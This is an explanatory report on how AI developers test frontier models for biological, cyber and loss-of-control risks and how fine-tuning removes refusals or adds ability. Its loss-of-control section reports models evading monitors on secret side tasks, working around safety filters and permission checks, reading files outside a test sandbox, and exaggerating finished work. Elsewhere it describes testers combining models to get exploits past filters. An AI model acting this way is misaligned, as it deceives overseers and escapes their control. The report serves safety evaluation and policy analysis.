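The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Testers can run the same exam on every new model and compare the results.

An exam measures a model's knowledge, but a weapons project also takes planning, materials and practical skill. A high score doesn't show that a novice could use the model's answers, or would even know what to ask.

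Refusals make scores harder to interpret. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the virology exam, ran four question sets on an unreleased model and compared it with others. On two of the sets, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than the new model on the ones they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have made two very knowledgeable models look weak. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

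Anthropic avoided much of this problem by using an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for the tests most prone to refusals, though even that version occasionally refused.

#### Long practical tasks

A long task requires the model to plan and carry out many steps, often with tools. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two such tasks in virology. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both just above the benchmark of 0.80.

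These scores are given for a written design, which can look right but fail in the laboratory. Anthropic plans to drop another automated biology test for the same reason, as its automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept ones that would not. Mythos 5.1 met all the marking criteria in only one of ten cases on that test, but Anthropic doubts that the scores are a good indication of real-world success.

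For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic used a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that has given the task to 57 skilled people since 2018. Participants receive a small set of biological sequences with experimental measurements, predict the measurements for other sequences, and then propose new sequences that would score well. The people had two to three hours, and the model had two hours.

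Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. It beat the 75th percentile of the human participants on design and the 90th on prediction, and one attempt beat the best human on prediction. The data had never been published, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Anthropic calls the skill "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. The high scores therefore don't show whether the model has crossed the threshold, although low scores would have been reassuring.

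#### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people try to get the model to do something dangerous. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate how useful it was from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it provided rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

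The biologists' median score was 2. Of three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. With so few raters, one person's prompting skill or scoring habits can greatly change the result.

The specialists rated most of their scenarios as largely feasible. But when Anthropic's STEM fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps. The difference suggests that the scenarios' feasibility came partly from the specialists themselves. According to Anthropic, the model made errors such as miscalculating by a factor of ten and presenting guesses as actual figures. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their work.

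Red-teaming can find problems that nobody thought to write a test question for, but the results depend heavily on who takes part. An expert's rating is also an opinion about how much the model helped. Measuring that help requires comparing how people perform with and without the model.

#### Uplift trials

A controlled uplift trial gives one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as web search. Both groups do the same task, and graders compare the results. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, but it is slow and expensive, and the task still has to be a safe substitute for the dangerous one.

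*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a small trial in which graduate-trained biologists had to predict the consequences of a biological threat that researchers had identified but not yet made public. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no statistically significant improvement over people who used web search. A strength of the trial was that participants could not look up the answer. But with ten people using the model, the trial would probably have detected only a very large benefit, and the model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what models can do in late 2026.

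Anthropic's more recent exercises use harmless problems and make different comparisons. For Mythos 5.1, the company paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

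The exercise tested whether generalists could catch up with specialists when both used the model. It didn't measure how much the model helped either group, because every team had it. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model, but people may misjudge this.

Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's successor, released on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. The exercise had two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and one involving rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The estimate was 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model.

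Participants had 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 days without the model, which, if correct, means the model made it about 7.5 times faster. But there was no group working without the model to check that estimate against. The quality of the work was also limited, since no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

#### What Anthropic concluded

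Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It used real-time conversation filters, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses, a plan for responding to new jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, mainly because of weaknesses seen in the exercises with people. The model rarely had new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, sometimes misrepresented earlier research, and wrote plans that ignored practical limits. Some of these weaknesses may have been worse in the helpful-only version that the red-teamers used, and Anthropic acknowledges that this possibility made it modestly less confident in its decision.

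Anthropic still restricted some advanced biology research in the general version, as it had for Mythos 5. These restrictions went further than those for weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore strengthened its safeguards before concluding that the model had crossed the next threshold.

Mythos 5.2 did modestly better than earlier models, and Anthropic again decided it had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that these methods would give advance warning of a model that does reach it. As before, Anthropic released the model in two versions. Organisations can apply for Mythos access for beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

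### Cyberattacks

Cyber tests can be much closer to the real activity. Testers can put real software with real flaws on an isolated computer, let the model attack it, and have another program check whether the attack worked, so the model gets no credit for convincingly describing an attack that fails.

Most of these tests concern exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make other software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in several environments:

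- **Firefox 147.** The model received known crashes in an old version of the browser and had to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5.
- **OSS-Fuzz.** The model had to find a flaw in open-source software without hints about where to look, then develop an exploit. It found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the other two models. It gained the highest level of control over 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.
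- **ExploitBench.** The model attacked 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs.

What a test counts can change how capable a model looks. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic found a large difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in how much control each model gained. If it had counted only the flaws each model found, Mythos 5.1 would have looked no more capable than Opus 5.

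ExploitBench also shows that a test can easily underestimate a model. It awards up to 16 points per run for progress towards a full exploit. When Mythos 5.1 made a single uninterrupted attempt, it averaged 11.80 points. When the testing software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early, as an attacker could, the average rose to 12.61.

The tests still leave out much of what a real attack involves. The Firefox environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences, and the model started with crashes that someone had already found. A real attacker also has to choose a target, get into its network and avoid its security staff. Some tests cover more of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests, describes eight challenges covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security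 (avoiding detection).

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. The model was completing more tasks on its own and getting closer to Tier 2, but the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability". The system card reports the model's results but gives no score that separates the tiers, so outsiders can't tell how much better the model would have had to do to reach Tier 2.

#### Testing the safeguards

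Anthropic considered the results strong enough to justify adding safeguards to Fable 5.1, the public version. One system looks inside the model for signs of cyber activity during every conversation, and a second model helps decide whether to block flagged conversations. On most services, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

This requires separate tests in which people try to get past the filters. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining the model's answers with work from a second, less capable model.

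Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little uplift in these cases. But testing Fable 5.1 by itself would have missed them, and SB 1047 listed combining a model with other software as one of its four kinds of modification.

### Loss of control

Developers test for two problems in this domain. An AI system might take harmful actions that nobody asked for and hide them from the people in charge. AI might also automate so much AI research that progress becomes too fast for people to manage safely.

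#### Acting against instructions

A model would need both the ability and the tendency to cause harm in this way, and developers test for them separately.

To test whether a model can evade monitoring, developers give it an ordinary task in a simulated computer system and instruct it to complete a harmful side task in secret. A second model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic reports that in one such test, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed the secret task undetected in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 15% of attempts both with and without extended reasoning, but against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used at the time.

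These figures measure the model and its monitor together. A better monitor would lower the success rate even if the model stayed the same, so Anthropic could argue that its oversight had roughly kept up. The figures don't show whether the model would try this without being instructed to.

Anthropic tests a model's tendencies by running it through many simulated conversations and looking for deception, cooperation with misuse and other bad behaviour. It also monitors how its own staff use the model. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, this monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal. An outside tester also caught it using a flaw to read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

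Real use can reveal behaviour that a simulation misses, but by then the model is already working with real files and systems. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

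#### Automated AI research

Earlier tests compared models with human experts on short research tasks, such as making a program run faster. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human results on many of these tasks. Anthropic no longer gives these tests much weight and didn't run them for Mythos 5.1.

Instead, it relies most on its own staff's experience. They used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work and found it was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished and ignored important instructions. This evidence is realistic because it comes from real work, but outsiders can't repeat the test, and the people judging the model work for the company that wants to release it.

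Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, in which a model has to diagnose technical problems that the company's engineers have already solved. The model sees the code, logs and internal messages as they were at the time. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

Outside evaluators have had similar difficulties. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that it would need to develop harder ones. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise.

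METR (2026) later found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Much of the disagreement over this threshold is about how well success on checkable tasks predicts success in research, where people often have to choose the question and work out what would count as an answer.

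The threshold can also be met without full automation, if AI dramatically speeds up progress. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress and found that it had not. It reached the same overall conclusion for Mythos 5.2, to which Mowshowitz objects. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If Anthropic and METR are measuring the same thing, METR's best estimate is just below a doubling and the top of its range is well above it, so the measurement is too uncertain to settle whether the pace has doubled.

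### How OpenAI and Google approach the same decision

OpenAI, by contrast, announced before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains that the company wanted to tell the public and security researchers about the possible change early.

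By the time of its release, Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2026). This means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across multiple well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

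OpenAI made Astra broadly available even though the model had reached the Critical level. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and added monitoring. At first, only a group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defensive work to follow, as OpenAI had set out beforehand.

Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had not reached Tier 2, its upper cyber tier, and OpenAI said that Astra had reached its Critical level, yet both companies gave the public a restricted version. The ratings alone don't show that Astra was better at hacking, because the companies define their levels differently. OpenAI's definition of Critical emphasises unknown flaws and well-protected systems, while Anthropic's Tier 2 requires complete operations and new attack methods.

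Google sets alert thresholds below its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber abilities but not the Critical Capability Level. An alert gives Google time to run more tests and prepare safeguards before a later model reaches the main threshold.

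Google defines its Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another set, called Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. With several levels, a company doesn't have to reduce its evidence to a single yes or no, but the public then needs to know which level a model has reached and what the company has promised to do about it.

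### Why developers assume a threshold has been reached

Developers used to look for evidence that a model was still below a threshold, and the easiest evidence was failure. If a model couldn't answer basic questions about a weapon, it was unlikely to guide someone through building one, so the developer didn't need to know exactly how capable it was.

That stopped working once models began to pass the tests. A model that outscores experts on a virology exam might be able to help a novice build a weapon, or it might just be good at exams. The developer needs a harder, more realistic test to find out. Such tests take time to design, and the most realistic ones involve recruiting people and watching them work for days, during which the next model may become ready for release.

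Wrongly assuming that a model is safe is also a much worse mistake than wrongly assuming that it is dangerous, because the developer could end up helping someone cause mass deaths. The opposite mistake still does harm, since the developer pays for safeguards it didn't need and annoys some users. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's cyber filters block some harmless work, and a security team that can't get help with a flaw may leave it open for longer.

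The choice is easier when the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had built its CB-1 protections for earlier models, so applying them to Mythos 5.1 took much less work than building them from scratch. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the corresponding protections are already in place. Since February 2026, its policy has put less emphasis on deciding whether models have crossed thresholds and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

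A statement that a model "may have" an ability could describe either a model that has barely reached the threshold or one that is far beyond it. The safeguards might be enough only for the first, and a developer that stops measuring once it has applied them could miss the difference.

Developers also don't apply the assumption to every risk. In a simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. It had similar doubts about its biology tests, but there it assumed the model had reached CB-1.

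Anthropic likewise still argues that its models fall short of the CB-2 and automated AI research thresholds, mostly by pointing to the models' weaknesses. These judgements depend on how serious the company thinks the weaknesses are. They may well be correct, and assuming that models had crossed every threshold would make the thresholds pointless. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but wanted to know what higher result would have changed it.

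## How much can modification after training change what a model can do?

Removing a model's safeguards after training is cheap and usually works, and the model mostly keeps the abilities they blocked. Adding new abilities costs more, and the size of the gain is much harder to predict. A test of the released version can miss the effects of both kinds of modification.

### Weakened safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of its answers that got the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50%.

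Harmless data had a smaller effect. Training on a public dataset of ordinary instructions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher this time because the two experiments used different standing instructions.) A business could therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

Both models are long out of date, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of modification on 21 of them. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. For each model and modification, they looked for the most harmful version whose score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Every model had at least one such version with a harmfulness score above 0.74.

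The 10% limit matters because a modification can damage a model's abilities as well as its refusals. Without the limit, one model's result on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model might agree to every request and get most of the answers wrong. The harmfulness score might not reveal this, because an answer can be specific and convincing without being correct.

Most of the models in *TamperBench* had 8 billion weights or fewer, but larger models don't seem to be safer. In early trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, Hossain and colleagues got scores of 0.86 and 0.93. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found much the same with the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while maintaining its performance on benchmarks.

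A more recent case is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that it was the strongest open-weight language model when researchers from Constellation, Brown University and other institutions evaluated it in April 2026. One tester cut its refusals from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. *Automated draft from LLL*, another summary of the study, reports that the model kept its core abilities. This is one person's result on one model, but a hobbyist could afford the cost.

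Most users wouldn't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Stripped copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The paper reports on a pilot test of 27 models' responses to requests for help with terrorism. Across the whole sample, the models fully refused 57% of the time. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

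#### Harmless fine-tuning in current models

Whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals depends largely on the kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models. Of 63 fine-tunes on general instruction data, 54 weakened refusals, and compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 15 to 22 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on data for a narrow task mostly changed compliance by a few points, though one maths dataset raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model.

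Those 63 fine-tunes used a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. Training all the weights did more damage, leaving models that complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

The study also found that copies of the same model, fine-tuned on the same data but with different random starting conditions, differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and data, some copies counted as weakened and others did not. Testing one fine-tuned copy therefore does not reliably predict how the next will behave, even when a customer follows the same fine-tuning procedure.

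#### Company fine-tuning services

When a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its own servers, it can inspect their data, run its own filters and withdraw the fine-tuned copy.

These controls haven't always been enough. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 and other models comply with harmful requests. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that three closed models had weaker safeguards after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, which a filter for harmful data would probably not block.

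Such findings can go out of date quickly, because a company can tighten its screening as soon as it learns of a weakness. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies people have already downloaded.

### How much refusals can hide

The risk depends on a model's knowledge as well as its compliance, since a model that knows nothing about weapons is little help even if it answers every question. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by multiplying a model's accuracy on questions related to dangerous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The "safety gap" is the difference between the result for the model with its safeguards removed and the result for the original.

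Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If someone removes most of its refusals so that it complies with 95% of dangerous requests, the score rises to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The model is then more than nine times as dangerous by this measure, although its knowledge has not changed.

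Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in two families of open-weight models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and found that it grew with model size. Larger models tend to contain more knowledge, so their refusals conceal more. A developer that tests only the released version will therefore tend to underestimate its most capable models the most. The measure is rough because it relies on multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless.

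### Added ability and the compute-equivalent gain

Improvements in ability are hard to compare. It isn't obvious whether ten more points on a maths test is a bigger change than ten more points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

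1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs on a test.
2. Make the change, such as giving the model a tool, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an unchanged model of the same family would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and the model solves 50% of a set of programming problems. The company then teaches it to use a tool, and it solves 60%. If a model without the tool would need 2 × 10^26 training operations to solve 60%, the compute-equivalent gain is (2 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^25) = 5.

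If teaching the model to use the tool took 1% of the original compute, the total would be 4.04 × 10^25 operations. That is well below California's threshold of 10^26, although on this test the model now performs like one trained with twice that many operations.

Davidson and colleagues worked out gains from published experiments. Most were above 5 and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%, though some changes made the model much more expensive to run:

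| Kind of change | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
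| Agent software | Letting the model try out code, review its mistakes and try again | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing among answers | Having a second model rate 100 solutions and submitting the best | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

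A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make the model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training tends to help with almost everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. The model with the calculator, search engine and other tools also had a translator, but it didn't get significantly better at translation.

The figures are rough for other reasons too. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. A very high figure may only mean that extra training barely helps on that test, so even a modest improvement looks like a huge amount of compute. The gains from different changes probably can't be multiplied together, because two changes may fix the same weakness. And C′ can't be calculated for a task that no model could do without agent software.

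The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which concerns improvements in training methods, treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. A technique that gives a fivefold gain in a small model may give a twofold or fiftyfold gain in a frontier one. This is a serious limitation for Davidson and colleagues, who relied mostly on experiments with models far smaller than today's.

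#### Newer estimates

The biggest change since 2023 is reasoning training, in which developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to make a model work through problems at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the compute-equivalent gain at roughly 10, with estimates from 1 to 100. For OpenAI's o1, the first such model, the gain over GPT-4o was about 9 on a test of difficult science questions.

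Part of the gain from reasoning training comes from the training itself and part from the longer thinking it makes possible. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a roughly even split for one pair of Claude models, but had to assume that the newer model differed from the older one only in its reasoning training. Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain.

Reasoning helped on most tests, though scores on about 10% of them essentially did not improve. Gains tended to be larger where answers were easy to check, as in maths. If that pattern holds for dangerous abilities, later training should improve models more at cyberattacks than at laboratory work, since a program can immediately check whether an exploit works.

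This kind of training can cost much more than the changes in the table. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that it cost about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, or about 20% of the cost of its base model's initial training.

Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improvements together make models about three times more efficient each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that rate, two years of new techniques would have the same effect as using about nine times the original compute.

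An outsider probably couldn't get gains this large from a model released today, because developers now do much of this work themselves. Wallace and colleagues expected further training of gpt-oss to improve it in particular areas without dramatically changing its general ability, because it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. When they asked the model each biology question several times and took the most common answer, its scores didn't improve. The large figures from 2023 mostly come from the first use of these techniques on fairly raw models, so they are a better guide to what a new technique might do than to what someone could gain by repeating the old ones.

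### Why the two effects need different tests

Thorough tests of a helpful-only model cover the worst case for lost safeguards, because removing safeguards by any method can at most produce a model that never refuses and keeps all its original abilities. Many attackers will end up with a less capable model, since crude methods damage it.

Modifications that add ability have no such end point. The gain depends on which tools, data and techniques people use and how much they spend, and some of the techniques don't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing models with the best enhancements available and treating the results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

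The gpt-oss tests show why a developer should measure the effects of removing refusals and increasing ability separately. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, as an attacker might, the modified model beat the human experts. Wallace and colleagues also tested a version with only the refusals removed, which let them attribute the improvements on their biology tests partly to the lost refusals and partly to greater ability.

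The source of the improvement affects what the developer should do next. If it comes mostly from removing refusals, the released model already has the ability, and anyone with a few hundred dollars may be able to use it. If it comes mostly from the extra training, the risk depends on who could do that training. OpenAI argued in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include a reasonable range of feasible modifications.

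### Could a malicious actor do it?

A common objection is that criminals and terrorists don't have a frontier developer's skill, data or computing power, so tests that assume they do will exaggerate the risk.

This objection is weak for removing refusals, because the work is cheap and one success is enough if the person shares the result. If 1,000 people tried independently and each had a one in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that removing refusals gets harder as models get larger and often makes the largest ones perform worse. But it also reports that people have removed them from large open-weight models within days of release.

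The objection is much stronger for added ability. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million for computing. They acknowledge that a novice probably couldn't assemble some of the data they used. Having many attackers also helps less here, because if the training costs $1 million, 1,000 people with $500 each will all fail for lack of money.

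But a state or a wealthy group could afford it, and an attacker may not have to do the expensive part. A university might, for good reasons, spend heavily on making an open-weight model better at biology and publish the result. The attacker would then only have to remove any remaining refusals.

Costs also fall, though nobody knows how fast. Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability include:

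- about 3 to 4 times, in the figures collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026
- a median of about 10 times in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from a method that its authors consider quite unreliable
- about 60 times in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

If the cost of adding a dangerous ability fell at the same rates, a $1 million project would cost about $110,000 after two years at the slowest estimated rate, $10,000 at the middle one and less than $300 at the fastest. These estimates are for training whole models, so they may not apply to fine-tuning, and specialist data and skilled people may not get cheaper nearly as quickly. But people can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, so an attacker who can't afford the work this year can wait for the cost to fall.

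## How do testers look for dangerous capabilities that fine-tuning could unlock?

Testers look for these capabilities by modifying the model themselves and measuring what the modified version can do. Their methods range from better prompts to training the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few developers report going beyond removing refusals, and OpenAI seems to be the only one that has published a full attempt to create the worst-case version.

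### Four ways to draw out more ability

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a model can diagnose faults in church organs. It has four options, starting with the one that changes the model least:

1. Better prompts, tools and more computing time. The testers reword the question, let the model search a repair manual and give it ten tries instead of one. The weights stay the same.
2. A helpful-only version. Removing refusals makes no difference to questions about organs, but it can make a great difference to questions about weapons.
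3. Fine-tuning on the kind of task in the test. The testers train the model on a set of solved organ faults, then give it new ones. A model may know a lot about organs but answer in generalities until it has seen what a good diagnosis looks like.
4. Malicious fine-tuning. The developer does what a capable attacker would do with a dangerous subject. It removes the refusals, trains the model extensively in that subject, gives it suitable tools and reports the best result it can get.

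Fine-tuning on a few examples mostly brings out what a model can already do, while malicious fine-tuning may also teach it something new.

### What companies report

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies reported about their test methods for models from 2025:

| Company and model | Prompts, tools or more computing time | Helpful-only version | Fine-tuning on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
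| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes, in weapons tests | None listed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes, but without saying in which tests | None listed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Even the methods that need the fewest resources vary a lot between developers. Google DeepMind gave its model 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests, while OpenAI counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked. Anthropic studied its model's failures in weapons tests and rewrote its prompts to address them.

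A company marked "not mentioned" may have run tests that it didn't report. But Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their models in the comparison, and tests on modified versions matter most for such models.

Developers have sometimes fine-tuned a model on tasks similar to those in the test. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, describe how Anthropic assessed Claude 3's weapons and cyber abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The paper's experiments give a reason to doubt that this training brought out everything Claude 3 could do.

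### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In the fullest published example of malicious fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues tested the larger of the two versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would make open-weight models significantly more dangerous than they already were.

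The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but left this out because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to raise it that far.

Wallace and colleagues compared the released model, a version with only its refusals removed, and versions they had trained further in one of the two domains. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few attackers could match.

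The researchers mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, it would presumably be below High too. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what capabilities attackers could already download.

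#### Results in biology

OpenAI set expert benchmarks for its four main biology tests. The modified model beat some of them:

| Test | Expert benchmark | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, about level with o3 |
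| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher benchmark | Below both, and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts and o3 |

The "strong expert" is at the 80th percentile, which means scoring higher than about 80% of the experts who took the test.

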